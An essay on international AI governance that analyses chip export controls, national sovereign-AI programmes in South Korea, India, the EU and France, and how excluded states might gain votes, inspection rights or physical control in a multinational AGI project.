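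A chip seller has to rely on the buyer instead. In January 2026 the United States set conditions for licensed sales of advanced chips to China. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the recipient must screen its customers to keep out unauthorised remote users, and an independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States. The applicant must also list remote users with links to China, Russia, Iran and several other countries.

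The laboratory test is the easiest of these conditions to enforce, because it takes place before export. The Institute for Security and Technology considers the licence requirements difficult to audit once the chips are in China. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, by the American think tank IAPS, concludes that nobody can feasibly control who uses the chips or for what, and that sales to civilian companies would therefore help the Chinese military too. It estimates that the rule could allow sales of about 890,000 chips, nearly two thousand times the number needed to train Kimi K2.5 in a year.

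Smuggling weakens controls further. Nanos and colleagues, who track chip supply for the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China. Part of their evidence is that China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China. These statistics include ordinary servers, but the high average prices of shipments through Malaysia and Indonesia suggest that many contained AI chips. They add that a Chinese company can still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

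A donor could instead limit the number of chips, which is easier to check than how people use them. The AI Diffusion Rule, the abandoned American rule of January 2025 on exports of weights, would also have limited chips by country. Tom's Hardware describes a limit of 50,000 chips per country for unverified buyers in the rule's middle tier, or 100,000 if their government reached an agreement with Washington.

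Forethought's limit for outsiders, 10<sup>27</sup> operations, is about what 79,000 H100s could perform in a year. A country with 50,000 H100s would need about 19 months to reach it, and one with 5,000 would need nearly 16 years. Yet 5,000 H100s could complete Kimi K2.5's final training run in about five weeks and GPT-5's in just over a year. An allotment of that size would give an excluded state real practice in building models, and the project could be fairly sure the state stayed below the limit without reading its data.

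The limit would become less reliable as training methods improved. If Kimi K2.5 really came close to GPT-5 with an eleventh of the compute, a fixed number of chips will train steadily more capable models, and the project would have to keep lowering the limit or accept more risk. States could also pool their allotments. Sixteen states with 5,000 chips each could reach Forethought's limit in a year if they could connect the chips well.

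## What national AI programmes show about what states want

Several governments are already buying chips and funding their own models, even though their citizens can subscribe to better American models and download good Chinese ones for free. The spending looks wasteful unless these governments want something that access does not give them, which officials usually call sovereignty.

### Four degrees of sovereign AI

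*The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) describes sovereign AI as a country's control over the models, computing infrastructure and data it relies on. A country can control some of these without the others.

| Degree | What the state controls | What a foreign government could still stop |
|---|---|---|
| Data at home | Where its records are stored | The model that reads them |
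| Hosting at home | The building and the power supply | The service, if a foreign company runs it |
| A domestic operator | The company that runs the model | New versions, if the model is foreign |
| The ability to train | The model and its successors | New chips and spare parts |

Local hosting protects a state less than it seems to. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), a note written just after the June cutoff, warns that keeping data and compute on French soil might help France negotiate with Washington but would not stop the United States from switching off American services. The US Commerce Department had addressed its order to Anthropic, which would have had to obey it in a French data centre too. The Council also notes that Adobe had suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 after an American executive order, and that a French judge at the International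 Criminal Court had lost access to American digital services because of US sanctions.

A domestic operator removes that weakness, but the state may still depend on a foreign developer for the model. Mistral, France's leading AI company, has opened its platform to other developers' open models, starting with Z.ai's GLM-5.2, according to French Tech Journal. A ministry that used GLM-5.2 there would have a French supplier but would still depend on Z.ai, a Chinese company, to publish the next model.

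South Korea wanted the highest degree of independence. When its science ministry chose five teams to build national AI models in 2025, it praised them for proposing to work "from scratch" (The Korea Times, *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project*, 2025).

### The argument from spending

Economists often infer what people want from what they buy, especially when they pass up something cheaper. Applied to AI, this "revealed preference" argument holds that many states must value capability above access, because they pay to build their own AI when they could get better and cheaper AI from abroad.

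South Korea's 2027 budget proposal seems to support this. *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조* (서, 2026) reports that the science ministry asked for 9.4 trillion won (about $7 billion) for AI, 84% more than in 2026. The ministry would spend 5.6 trillion won on obtaining top-tier models and technology, about three times the 1.9 trillion won for AI services and their use.

But the ministry's budget does not show that states prefer national models to foreign access. Korean companies and households pay for foreign models themselves, so that spending never appears in the budget. States also pay for national models on top of foreign access, which shows only that they think access alone is not enough.

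A state replacing a foreign service with a domestic one would be better evidence. Nolan reports that the European Parliament replaced Google with Qwant, a French search engine, and that Germany, France and the Netherlands have moved public-sector systems off Microsoft. But a slightly worse product is usually good enough for search and office work. No government has given up foreign frontier AI in the same way, and the EU's cybersecurity agency accepted Mythos 5 when Anthropic finally offered it.

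### What four programmes have bought

South Korea started its national AI programme with a contest and about 200 billion won ($136 million), according to The Korea Times (2025). It wanted a model with 95% of the performance of the world's best. In August 2026 the highest-scoring Korean entry, from a start-up called Motif, scored 47 on an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, while a Claude Opus model scored 63, as Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026) reports. That is 75% of the top score. The judges then eliminated Motif, apparently because users found its model less useful. The surviving teams had scored 37, 35 and 31, according to Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*, so the best of them reached 59% of the top score.

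The ministry decided that it had spread its money too thinly. Each surviving team was getting 1,000 rented Nvidia chips, at a cost of about 40 billion won, according to Money Today's *Second round of the extended match* (2026). For 2027 the government proposed a separate frontier project with an equity investment of 4.7 trillion won. Of this, 3.9 trillion would buy 10,000 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion would go to training data (Nam, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, 2026). Companies would have to match the state's money. Even if the new chips were no faster than H100s, 10,000 of them could complete GPT-5's estimated final training run in about six months.

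These are the government's proposed figures. The National Assembly cut 6.2 trillion won from the overall budget and added 10.3 trillion before passing it on 2 December (Oh, 2026, *2027 budget of KRW 825T approved, targets help in everyday living*).

India has spread its support much more widely. Its government approved 103.7 billion rupees (a little over $1 billion) for the IndiaAI Mission, according to Digital India's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Ecosystem with Affordable Compute and Startup Support*. India's Press Information Bureau says more than 38,000 chips are available at 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour, and twelve start-ups have been chosen to build models. But veda.ng (2026), an independent site that draws on answers to parliament, found that the mission had received only 4 billion rupees by early February 2026, less than 4% of the approved sum. It also found no proof that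 users were keeping anywhere near 38,000 chips busy.

The EU has announced the largest sums and is the vaguest about their source. On 3 June 2026 the European Commission published a package that aims for €422 billion of investment over a decade in chips, data centres, cloud services, AI and open-source software. Nolan reports that the Commission had not confirmed how to finance the package, and that only about 10% of public cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European standard. Funding for the AI Gigafactories is firmer, with up to €10 billion from the EU and national governments, which the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026) expects to attract another €20 billion from investors. In February the Commission also opened a competition that will fund one project to train a frontier model, according to EuroHPC JU.

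France has its own programme and a company, Mistral, that already sells models. French Tech Journal's *La Machine #91* reports that Mistral raised €3 billion in September 2026 in a round led by Samsung of South Korea. Mistral's first large data centre runs on 18,000 Nvidia GB200 systems, according to NVIDIA.

| Programme | Public money | Chips | Models | What is still foreign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
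| South Korea | 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) proposed for the frontier project | 10,000 Vera Rubins planned | Three teams still competing; best score 59% of the leader's | Most of the chips |
| India | 103.7 billion rupees approved, 4 billion received by February 2026 | More than 38,000, owned by private providers | Several, mainly for Indian languages | Most of the chips |
| EU | Up to €10 billion for gigafactories | Up to seven centres, not yet built | One frontier project to be funded | Chips, at least at first |
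| France | €655 million added in June 2026 | 18,000 Nvidia systems at Mistral | Mistral's, which trail the American leaders | Chips, some investors, some hosted models |

None of the four could keep expanding for long if the United States stopped chip sales. More than four-fifths of South Korea's frontier budget would go on Nvidia hardware, so its ability to train models would depend on an American company.

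### Growth, prestige, language and chip sales

Governments might spend this money even if they had no fear of a cutoff. South Korea presented its AI and chip spending as a remedy for low growth, according to *Gov't bets big on AI, chips for 2027 budget* (Jun, 2026). Its three "megaprojects", in semiconductors, data centres and AI for machines such as robots, would get 21.3 trillion won, more than four times as much as the frontier project. The European Commission expects its gigafactories to create steady demand for processors that European companies have yet to design. Industrial policy probably explains most of the spending on chips and data centres. It is a less convincing explanation for the Korean frontier model, which would have to compete with free Chinese ones, although the government says it is taking equity so that the public can share any returns.

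Prestige matters too. Energy Connects' *Macron's G7 Legacy Hangs on Fickle AI Funding and Data Centers* (2026), a Bloomberg story, describes Macron, with less than a year left in office, as wanting to be remembered for putting Europe back in the technology race. If prestige were the main motive, announcements would run well ahead of spending, as they have in India and the EU, but slow officials would also produce that gap.

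Language is a strong motive in India. Construction World's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Tools Courses and Compute Capacity* reports that models from Sarvam AI, BharatGen and others sometimes beat leading frontier models on regional tests, especially at understanding documents. But a state that only wanted better service in its own language could adapt a foreign open-weight model, as Singapore did with Qwen. Language does not explain why South Korea insists on building from scratch, which is more expensive.

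Chip makers gain when every country builds its own system instead of sharing one. Nvidia and France's public AI Factory run a start-up programme that GENCI's *AI Factory France × NVIDIA Program Launches at VivaTech* (2026) presents as unprecedented in Europe. Sales efforts like this may well affect how much governments buy, but they can't explain why the Korean evaluation credited one team, Upstage, for running its model on Korean chips.

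South Korea's demand for models built from scratch and its credit for domestic chips are the best signs that it wants capability for its own sake. The evidence is weaker for the other three, whose spending would look much the same if they cared only about growth.

### Before and after 12 June 2026

The June cutoff was a natural experiment that lets researchers compare states' behaviour before and after it. If states had been relying on American goodwill, losing access should have made them spend more on their own systems.

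It changed what politicians said. Nolan quotes a former French prime minister, Édouard Philippe, who called AI infrastructure as essential as electricity and warned that others can switch off infrastructure they control. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Germany's interior minister said the country urgently had to catch up, according to DW.

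The effect on spending is much harder to find. Four days after the order, the French prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced another €655 million for AI. Modern Ghana's *France powers ahead in AI development, with more funding, public service tools* (2026) quotes him saying that France must not "depend on the goodwill of certain partners". Governments rarely put together a plan of that size in four days, so the cutoff probably affected what he said more than the amount he announced.

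The EU's plans were older still. The Commission's president had announced €20 billion for gigafactories in February 2025, and by that October the EU was already warning in a strategy document that others could "weaponize" Europe's reliance on foreign AI, as Semafor reported. The June package came out nine days before the cutoff, and DigiconAsia expected negotiations over its two main bills to take 18 to 24 months. Mistral's funding round also fits this pattern. Nolan wrote in mid-June that the company was reportedly in talks to raise $3.5 billion, almost exactly what it raised in September.

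South Korea is the best candidate for a real change, because its government proposed the frontier project in the months after the cutoff, with a budget more than twenty times what it had set aside for the first contest. However, Nam reports that Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, dated the change in global competition to the preview of Claude Mythos in April. His minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, cited cybersecurity threats and problems that earlier AI could not solve (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). Ryu did say in August that leading countries were starting to treat AI models as national security assets. He may have had the June order in mind, but he did not mention it.

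Some governments responded by asking for better access. Austria urged the EU to explore giving Anthropic a home in Europe (Stanciuc, 2026). That would help only if it took the company out of American jurisdiction, and putting a few servers in Vienna would not do that. At the G7 summit, President Macron strongly urged Donald Trump not to keep the best models for Americans. He also promised more money for French AI, which an Associated Press story in Newsday (2026) describes as an insurance policy in case cooperation broke down. Macron, at least, seems to have wanted access most, with French capability as a precaution.

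The loss of access to Fable 5 was a poor natural experiment. Every foreign government lost access on the same day, so there is no unaffected group for comparison. Mythos had already alarmed many of them two months earlier, and access returned before most parliaments could have voted on a response.

### What a weaker model is worth

Critics of national models doubt that anyone will use them. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, expects Korean companies and public bodies to drop the national model as soon as a Korean frontier model exists, and wonders why the government should keep paying for both. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University points out that the frontier will have moved by next year. A project that takes two years to reach a fixed target may finish well behind the frontier.

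The sums are also small by the standards of the leading companies. Shamir (2026), in *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, reports that Anthropic agreed to pay its competitor xAI $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity. South Korea's frontier budget would cover less than three months of those payments, or less than six with the companies' matching money. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor whom Nolan interviewed, questions whether Europe should race to close a gap of a few percentage points. She would rather Europe built smaller, cheaper models and formed alliances with like-minded countries.

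Shamir, an analyst at the research institute RAND Europe, accepts much of this. In June he thought the short-term loss to Europe would be modest, because other models could do most of the same work, and he expected access to return. He still wants Europe to build its own models as well as work with American companies, to keep its options open.

The value of that option depends on what else is available. Suppose the state in the earlier examples, whose free fallback is worth 60 units a year, can build a national model worth 75 for 5 units a year. Its loss in the first year of a cutoff then falls from 50 units to 35. As insurance against a cutoff lasting a year, the programme is worthwhile only if the yearly chance of a cutoff is above a third, which is high for a friendly supplier.

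Bargaining is a better reason to build a national model. The provider can demand no more than the state would lose in a cutoff, so a national model lowers the most the provider can demand by 15 units, even if no cutoff ever happens. If the provider would otherwise have demanded the maximum every year, the state spends 5 units a year on the model and saves 15. The model saves the state nothing if the provider would have asked for little anyway.

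Both calculations assume that the national model is better than the free one. South Korea's models probably aren't better for general work, since Bae told parliament that the aim was to bring them closer to the open-weight models in use around the world. They could still matter in fields where the country would not trust a Chinese model. SK Telecom, one of the three remaining teams, has already supplied a model for defence use.

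A state may gain more bargaining power from other assets than from its own model. Shamir suggests that Europe build data centres quickly and host American AI companies that are short of compute, which would give those companies something to lose in a dispute. The French Council agrees that hosting could help in negotiations but still wants France to build frontier models, using a reserved share of Europe's public computing power. However, hosting gives a state leverage mainly over the company, which in June was already on the users' side.

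At the G7 summit Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, told leaders that democracies should make sure they produce "the second most capable AI" as well as the most capable. Under a monopoly, the second most capable AI would be every excluded state's fallback. One good model that many of these states shared would limit the project's demands more than a dozen national models that were all worse than the model available for free.

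## A say in how the project is run

Excluded states that shared a good model would have some bargaining power, and they might use it to ask for a say in the project's decisions. A decision right could only make a cutoff or an unwelcome demand less likely; it would not improve any state's fallback. If a state would lose 50 units from a cutoff, and the chance of one is 10% each year, its expected loss is 5 units a year. A vote that halved that chance would reduce the expected loss to 2.5 units a year.

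### From a briefing to control

| Right | What the state can do | What the project can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Read test results, incident reports and plans | Choose what to leave out |
| Inspection | Test the model or visit the data centres itself | Release the model whatever the inspectors find |
| Consultation | Object before the decision | Go ahead anyway |
| Vote | Change the result if enough others agree | Outvote the state |
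| Veto | Stop any decision on an agreed list | Anything that is not on the list |
| Control over what the agreement leaves open | Decide every question that nobody foresaw | Only what the agreement allows |

Suppose the project plans to sell a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. A state with a right to information might hear about the sale a month ahead and have time to patch its power grid. If it could also inspect the model, its own experts could check how dangerous it was. With a veto, the state could delay the sale until the patches were ready.

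The order is only a rough guide. A veto is of little use to a government that does not know what it is approving, so the stronger rights depend on the weaker ones. A veto also only blocks decisions, so a state could use one to stop a dangerous release but not to obtain a vaccine, unless it traded its consent for the vaccine.

### Britain's testers

Since 2023, the leading American developers had voluntarily let Britain's AI Security Institute test their models before release, but this arrangement guaranteed little. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners got the models. Anthropic appears to have complied,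 since it kept Mythos 5.1 from the institute and gave it only to American organisations.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times, though neither the White House nor the two companies immediately confirmed this. If the report was right, the testers lost a few weeks and then returned to the same voluntary arrangement, which either a developer or its government can end again.

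Britain was allowed to inspect only as a favour, even though it is a close ally and the developers had found its institute worth working with. A state of fifty million people with no such institute could expect less. A treaty could make inspection a right by forbidding the project to release a model until the inspectors had finished, so shutting them out would delay the release.

Such a clause would be hard to negotiate. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* notes that states are less willing to agree to monitoring the more intrusive it is, partly because they fear inspectors will pass secrets to their adversaries. It suggests automated monitoring, which might check large training runs without exposing what is in them.

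### What no agreement can list

Even a long treaty would leave something out. Grossman and Hart's economic theory of this problem, in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), divides rights over an asset into specific rights, which a contract lists, and residual rights, which cover everything else. Listing every right for every possible future would cost too much, so somebody has to hold the residual rights. Grossman and Hart define ownership as holding those residual rights.

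Their simplest example is a publisher who orders a fixed number of copies of a book from a printer. The book sells unexpectedly well and the publisher wants more copies, but the contract does not mention a second print run, so the owner of the press decides whether to print more. The two will probably agree on a second run, since both can gain from it, but the printer can demand a larger share of the profit because it can refuse.

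The prospect of that bargain affects what states do beforehand. Suppose a state could spend 30 units adapting its hospitals to the project's model, and would gain 50 if the project then let it use a new version that their agreement does not cover. Once the state has spent the 30, the project can refuse access unless it gets half the gain. The state would keep 25 and end up 5 worse off than if it had done nothing. If it expects this, it won't adapt the hospitals, and the net gain of 20 is lost. If the state had enough control over access to keep 40 of the 50, it would go ahead.

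Giving the state that control takes it away from the project. If outsiders could claim most of the value of each new version, the project would have less reason to build it. Grossman and Hart conclude that one side should own everything when its investment matters much more than the other's. For a monopoly project, this would usually favour leaving control with the people who build the model. However, the theory covers only which arrangement produces the most total value, and an excluded state also cares about how much power others have over it.

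The theory assumes that the parties can enforce the rights they wrote down, have the same information and can renegotiate without difficulty. Between states, no court can force a government to hand over an AI model, and the project would know far more about the model than anyone outside. The project could therefore break the agreement's terms as well as exploit what the agreement leaves out. Grossman and Hart add that if renegotiation is difficult, control affects how much value there is to share as well as who gets it. These differences make residual control more important between states than between firms.

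Inspection may be a residual right. The main theory assumes that an outsider can carry out any audit that an owner can, with the exception, in a footnote, that the right to audit may sometimes come only with ownership. The British case fits the exception better, because nothing obliged the developers to admit the testers. The companies, and the government that had power over them, still decided whether to let the testers in.

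### Why a promise of benefits may not last

A project could offer excluded states a yearly payment instead of a vote. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), Acemoglu and Robinson explain why people might refuse such an offer. They argue that rich elites in nineteenth-century Europe gave poorer people the vote, knowing it would raise taxes, because the elites feared revolution and could not make a believable promise to keep paying once the danger had passed.

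In their model, the poor can threaten a revolution only in some years, for instance when they are well organised or the government is weak, and the elite pays them only in those years. If the threat appears in one year out of five and the payment is 10 units, the poor can expect an average of only 2 units a year. If a revolution would bring them 6 a year, they will reject a promise of such payments. The vote satisfies them because a poor majority can then set taxes every year, even when it can't revolt.

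A frequent threat of revolution makes the vote less necessary. If the poor can threaten revolution in four years out of five, they can expect an average of 8 units a year and will accept the payments. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may be why Britain and France extended the vote, while Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, created a welfare state instead.

For excluded states, a share of the outputs is like the payments, and decision rights are like the vote. A country that makes machines the project needs every year can trust a promise of medicines or money, because it can threaten to stop supplying the machines in any year. A state whose only leverage is its signature on a treaty loses that leverage when it signs, so it should ask for votes on how the project is run before then.

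The comparison with states is weak in three places. The most serious is that the poor in the model can take over the country's wealth, whereas excluded states could not vote themselves into possession of the project's AI or easily seize it. They could refuse to supply the project, try to steal its weights or even attack its data centres, but that leverage might also disappear for good as the AI improved.

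The model also assumes that nobody can take the vote away again. A government can leave a treaty or stop obeying it.

Finally, the poor become a majority when they get the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson note that extending the vote would have no value as a commitment if it left the poor in a minority, because the elite would still set the taxes. Any design that gives one country more than half the votes has this problem. A minority could protect its benefits only if the treaty specified them and let the minority veto amendments. It would then have a specific right to outputs, protected by a decision right.

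The history behind the theory is also disputed. Acemoglu and Robinson quote Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced Britain's 1832 reform, as saying that he wanted to prevent the need for revolution. Osborne (2024), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, argues that they misinterpret his statements. *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) discusses a correction that Acemoglu and Robinson had to make to their proposition about when an elite will extend the vote. And many rulers seem to have lost power through their own mistakes rather than sharing it by calculation. The point about promises is still a good one, because a state can see that a project might stop paying once it no longer had to, whatever caused the 1832 reform.

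### How much a vote is worth

A member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its influence. Suppose a project has four members, A, B, C and D, with 50, 20, 20 and 10 votes. The quota is the number of votes needed to pass a proposal.

The Banzhaf index measures a member's influence by how often its support is decisive. A member is decisive in a group that could pass a proposal with that member but not without it. The index counts these groups for each member, and a member's power is its share of the total for all members.

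At a quota of 51, seven groups can pass a proposal: A with any one of the others, A with any two, and all four together. All seven would fail without A. B, C and D are each decisive only when paired with A alone, because in any larger group A would still have another partner if one of them left. The counts are therefore 7, 1, 1 and 1.

At a quota of 71, only four groups can pass a proposal: A with any two of the others, and all four together. A is decisive in every one of these groups, and each of the others is decisive in two.

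| Member | Votes | Times decisive at 51 | Power at 51 | Times decisive at 71 | Power at 71 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 7 | 70% | 4 | 40% |
| B | 20 | 1 | 10% | 2 | 20% |
| C | 20 | 1 | 10% | 2 | 20% |
| D | 10 | 1 | 10% | 2 | 20% |

D has half as many votes as B but the same power under either rule. The higher quota doubles D's power without giving it more votes, so a small state negotiating with the project should care at least as much about the quota as about its number of votes.

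The index treats every combination of members as equally likely, which is unrealistic if some of them are allies. If B and C always vote together, then at a quota of 71, A needs both of them and never needs D, so D's power falls from 20% to zero. The index also doesn't account for who decides what comes to a vote. If the project never put its training plans on the agenda, members' votes would give them no say over those plans.

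### Votes, seats and benefits in the published designs

The best real example is Intelsat, whose founding members agreed on its voting rules in 1964. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that members had votes in proportion to their expected use of the satellites, estimated from telephone traffic. This gave the United States 60.1% of the votes. New members would reduce that share, but never below 50.5%, so the United States could decide ordinary questions alone. For fourteen kinds of important decision, it also needed members with another 12.5% of the votes, so it needed the support of at least some Europeans. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

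Forethought's own design for an AI project follows this closely.

| Design | Votes | Seats | Benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat, 1964 | By use; United States 60.1% | An interim committee | Satellite service, returns on investment and free access to inventions |
| Intelsat, 1973 | By use, with the United States capped at 40%; one vote per country in an assembly | A board, by share | Much the same, with more room for regional systems |
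| Forethought | By equity; United States 52% | Countries with more than 1% of the investment | Profits and chips for members; profits and limited access for outsiders in good standing |
| MAGIC | Not specified | Not specified | Shared fairly among all signatories |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Control by a broad coalition | A partnership of governments and companies | Access for members and for people whom the market serves badly |

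In Forethought's design, the United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to make ordinary decisions alone (100% of the voting power on the Banzhaf index). Major decisions, such as releasing weights or deploying a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. To reach two-thirds of the votes, the United States would need another 14.7 percentage points, and the other eight founders would have 15 between them. Their main protection is the requirement for six founders to agree, because any four founders could block a major decision however many votes the rest had.

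Excluded states have no part in this. Deciding whether a country is in good standing is itself a major decision, so the state of fifty million could lose its profits, access and trade in a vote it had no say in. Even if the 10% of equity reserved for such countries carried votes, they might have no power. If the other founders voted as one bloc and the later investors as another, the United States could reach two-thirds with either and would never need the 10%.

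A state could instead buy a seat on the board. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the project had to raise that much, a seat would cost more than $10 billion, nearly three times what South Korea proposed to spend on its frontier project.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* offers membership more widely but is less specific about members' power. Its project would hold a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI, and would have to promise early on that every nation could join. The paper says this would let states otherwise left out of the race influence the direction of AI, but it gives them no votes or seats. *Taking control* (2023), which also proposes MAGIC, promises the world "democratic oversight" and would let innovation go ahead once world leaders and experts had judged it safe. An excluded state would need to know which leaders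 would decide and what would happen if they disagreed.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* describes four bodies. One of them, the Frontier AI Collaborative, could give countries access to its safe technology in return for stricter regulation or limits on military AI. Members would gain outputs and access, but they would need some control over the terms to be sure of keeping both.

*Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* instead proposes that private companies build AGI and investors all over the world own their shares. This would be quicker to set up than a treaty organisation, and a government could buy shares without being invited. But a company's home government could overrule its shareholders, as Washington overruled Anthropic in June 2026. The proposal includes measures to make expropriation, which is part of this danger, less likely.

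The choice of voting rule depends heavily on who writes it. According to *Lit review of some international organisations*, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund began with weighted votes, and developing countries opposed this in the 1960s and 1970s. The United States kept developing countries out of the first Intelsat talks partly because it expected them to want one vote per country. One compromise is to require a majority within each group. The fund that helps poorer countries replace ozone-destroying chemicals does this with its donors and recipients. A similar rule would give excluded states a joint veto without letting any one of them stop the project.

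Intelsat also does not fit neatly with the theory that the powerful share control only under threat. Forethought finds that the United States faced no substantial pressure from its partners to share, and that the Europeans soon realised they could not build a rival system. Washington wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and influence in developing countries. Acemoglu and Robinson discuss a similar explanation for the extension of the vote, in which one part of an elite brings in new voters to beat another. An excluded state might therefore get more from two great powers competing for its support than from any threat it could make. A monopoly over AI would weaken that competition, though other rivalries between the great powers could continue.

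### Who holds the machines

A project that controlled its own data centres could ignore a vote it lost. If its AI also gave it overwhelming military and economic power, the members who outvoted it could do little in response.

Intelsat is a somewhat reassuring precedent. An American company managed the satellites, and the US government controlled all the rockets that launched them. Yet in 1973 the United States accepted a 40% cap on its votes and agreed to hand over management by 1979. But it had promised from the start to renegotiate, expected its technical lead to shrink, and needed other countries to allow ground stations and reserve radio frequencies. A country with a growing lead in AI would have fewer reasons to keep such a promise.

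Forethought therefore wants the founders to divide physical control as well as votes. Half of the computing power would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries. The leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. The project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, and decrypting them would require two-thirds of the founders.

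Cryptographers already know how to split a key this way. Suppose two people must cooperate to recover a secret number. The number can be the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each person gets one other point on the line. Together they can draw the line and read off the number, but one point alone reveals nothing, because a line through it could cross the axis at any height. To require six of the nine founders, the project would use a curve that takes six points to determine.

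This protects a stored model better than a running one. The chips have to decrypt the weights to run the model, and the country hosting the chips could then try to copy the decrypted weights. Sealed hardware would make this harder, but the host might eventually break the seal. Splitting the data centres between countries helps deter seizure. If the United States seized its half, it would lose the other half and perhaps its future supply of chips and of the machines that make them.

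A founder could also use its switch by mistake or as blackmail. If each of nine founders had an independent 2% chance of doing so each year, the chance of at least one such shutdown would be about 17% a year. Requiring three founders to act together would cut this to less than 0.1%. But it would also give a host that had decided to take over the project more time, since it would only have to keep the others from agreeing to a shutdown.

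Divided control has other drawbacks. The project would have to guard more sites, and training one model across distant data centres is harder because the chips constantly exchange data. Forethought accepts that an international project would probably be more bureaucratic than an American one and could fall behind its competitors, but it tentatively considers the protection against dictatorship worth these risks and drawbacks.

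None of this gives an excluded state a key or a switch. It could ask for one, or offer to host a data centre, which would give it something to withhold in a dispute. Without any physical control, its votes would depend on the other members' willingness to defend them.

### Deadlock

Rules that give small members more power also make it harder to decide anything. The four members in the example can vote for or against a proposal in sixteen combinations. Seven of those combinations pass it at a quota of 51, but only four do at a quota of 71.

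Intelsat dealt with this by lowering the voting threshold for certain matters, such as budgets and launches, if members had not agreed after 60 days. The United States then needed only 8.5% of the votes beyond its own, instead of 12.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it indefinitely.

The same device could eliminate a small member's power. Suppose the quota in the example falls from 71 to 61 after 60 days. A can then pass a proposal with either B or C, but not with D alone, and no larger group needs D's votes to reach the quota. D's power falls from 20% to zero, so the other members could remove its influence by waiting 60 days.

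The voting rule also determines what happens while members disagree. A deadlock blocks a model's release if release needs a two-thirds vote, but it lets a training run continue if stopping the run needs one. A cautious state would want to require a two-thirds vote to release dangerous models. But a state waiting for medicines might regret the same rule if members argued for a year over whether to release them, so the treaty should let a simple majority release harmless outputs.

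### Leaks through member staff

More members would mean more people who could leak secrets. Suppose each country sends 20 people with full access, and each person has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking something serious in a year. Nine countries would send 180 people, and the chance of at least one serious leak that year would be about 16%. With 190 countries and 3,800 people, a leak would be almost certain.

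*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* proposes limiting the danger by letting every country join the ban on outside development but admitting few people to the research. The project would choose staff for their expertise, check their backgrounds and possible conflicts of interest, and keep them in separate groups that each knew only part of the work. Anyone who revealed secrets could go to prison. The proposal cites the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, as evidence that 130,000 people can keep a secret. But Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who came to the Manhattan Project with the British delegation, passed details of the bomb to the Soviet Union.

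A state can take part in decisions without having a copy of the model. A delegate who votes on whether to release a model needs the test results but not the weights, and an inspector can test the model on the project's own computers. Decision rights therefore add much less proliferation risk than sharing the weights would. The hardest thing to protect would be knowledge of how to train models more efficiently. MAGIC's own research might find ways to get the same ability from a much smaller system, and a visiting scientist could take such a method home without copying any files.

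## Technology-transfer promises in the ozone and climate treaties

In 1990 governments promised to take "every practicable step" to get ozone-safe technology to poorer countries, and in 1992 rich countries promised to take "all practicable steps" to do the same with climate technology. The world has since phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, while developing countries have complained about the climate promise for three decades. The two promises had almost the same wording, so an excluded state hoping to get AI by treaty would need to know what else made the ozone promise work.

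### Time, money and technology

Manufacturers were using chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, foam and spray cans when scientists found that these chemicals destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments committed to phasing them out. Poorer countries used few CFCs, but their use was growing and could have undone everyone else's cuts, so the treaty offers them time, money and technology.

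Article 5 of the Montreal Protocol gives extra time to developing countries that use less than 0.3 kg of the listed chemicals per person each year. Rich countries had to give up CFCs by 1996, while Article 5 countries had to halve their use by 2005 and end it by 2010.

Under Article 10, rich countries pay "all agreed incremental costs", a phrase that already appears in UNEP's *Draft Decisions on the Financial Mechanism* (1990). These are the net costs that a conversion adds for a company, and the parties explicitly included patents and royalties among them. If a factory needs $1 million of new equipment and a $50,000 licence, but saves $150,000 because the new chemical is cheaper, the grant is $900,000.

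*Article 10A* of the Montreal Protocol, published by the Ozone Secretariat, requires each party to try to ensure that developing countries quickly get the best available substitutes for ozone-depleting substances, "under fair and most favourable conditions". The article binds governments, but private companies owned most of the technology. In *Achieving Objectives of Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, a collection of case studies for the UN's trade and development body, Jha and Hoffmann observe that governments have mostly been reluctant to pressure those companies.

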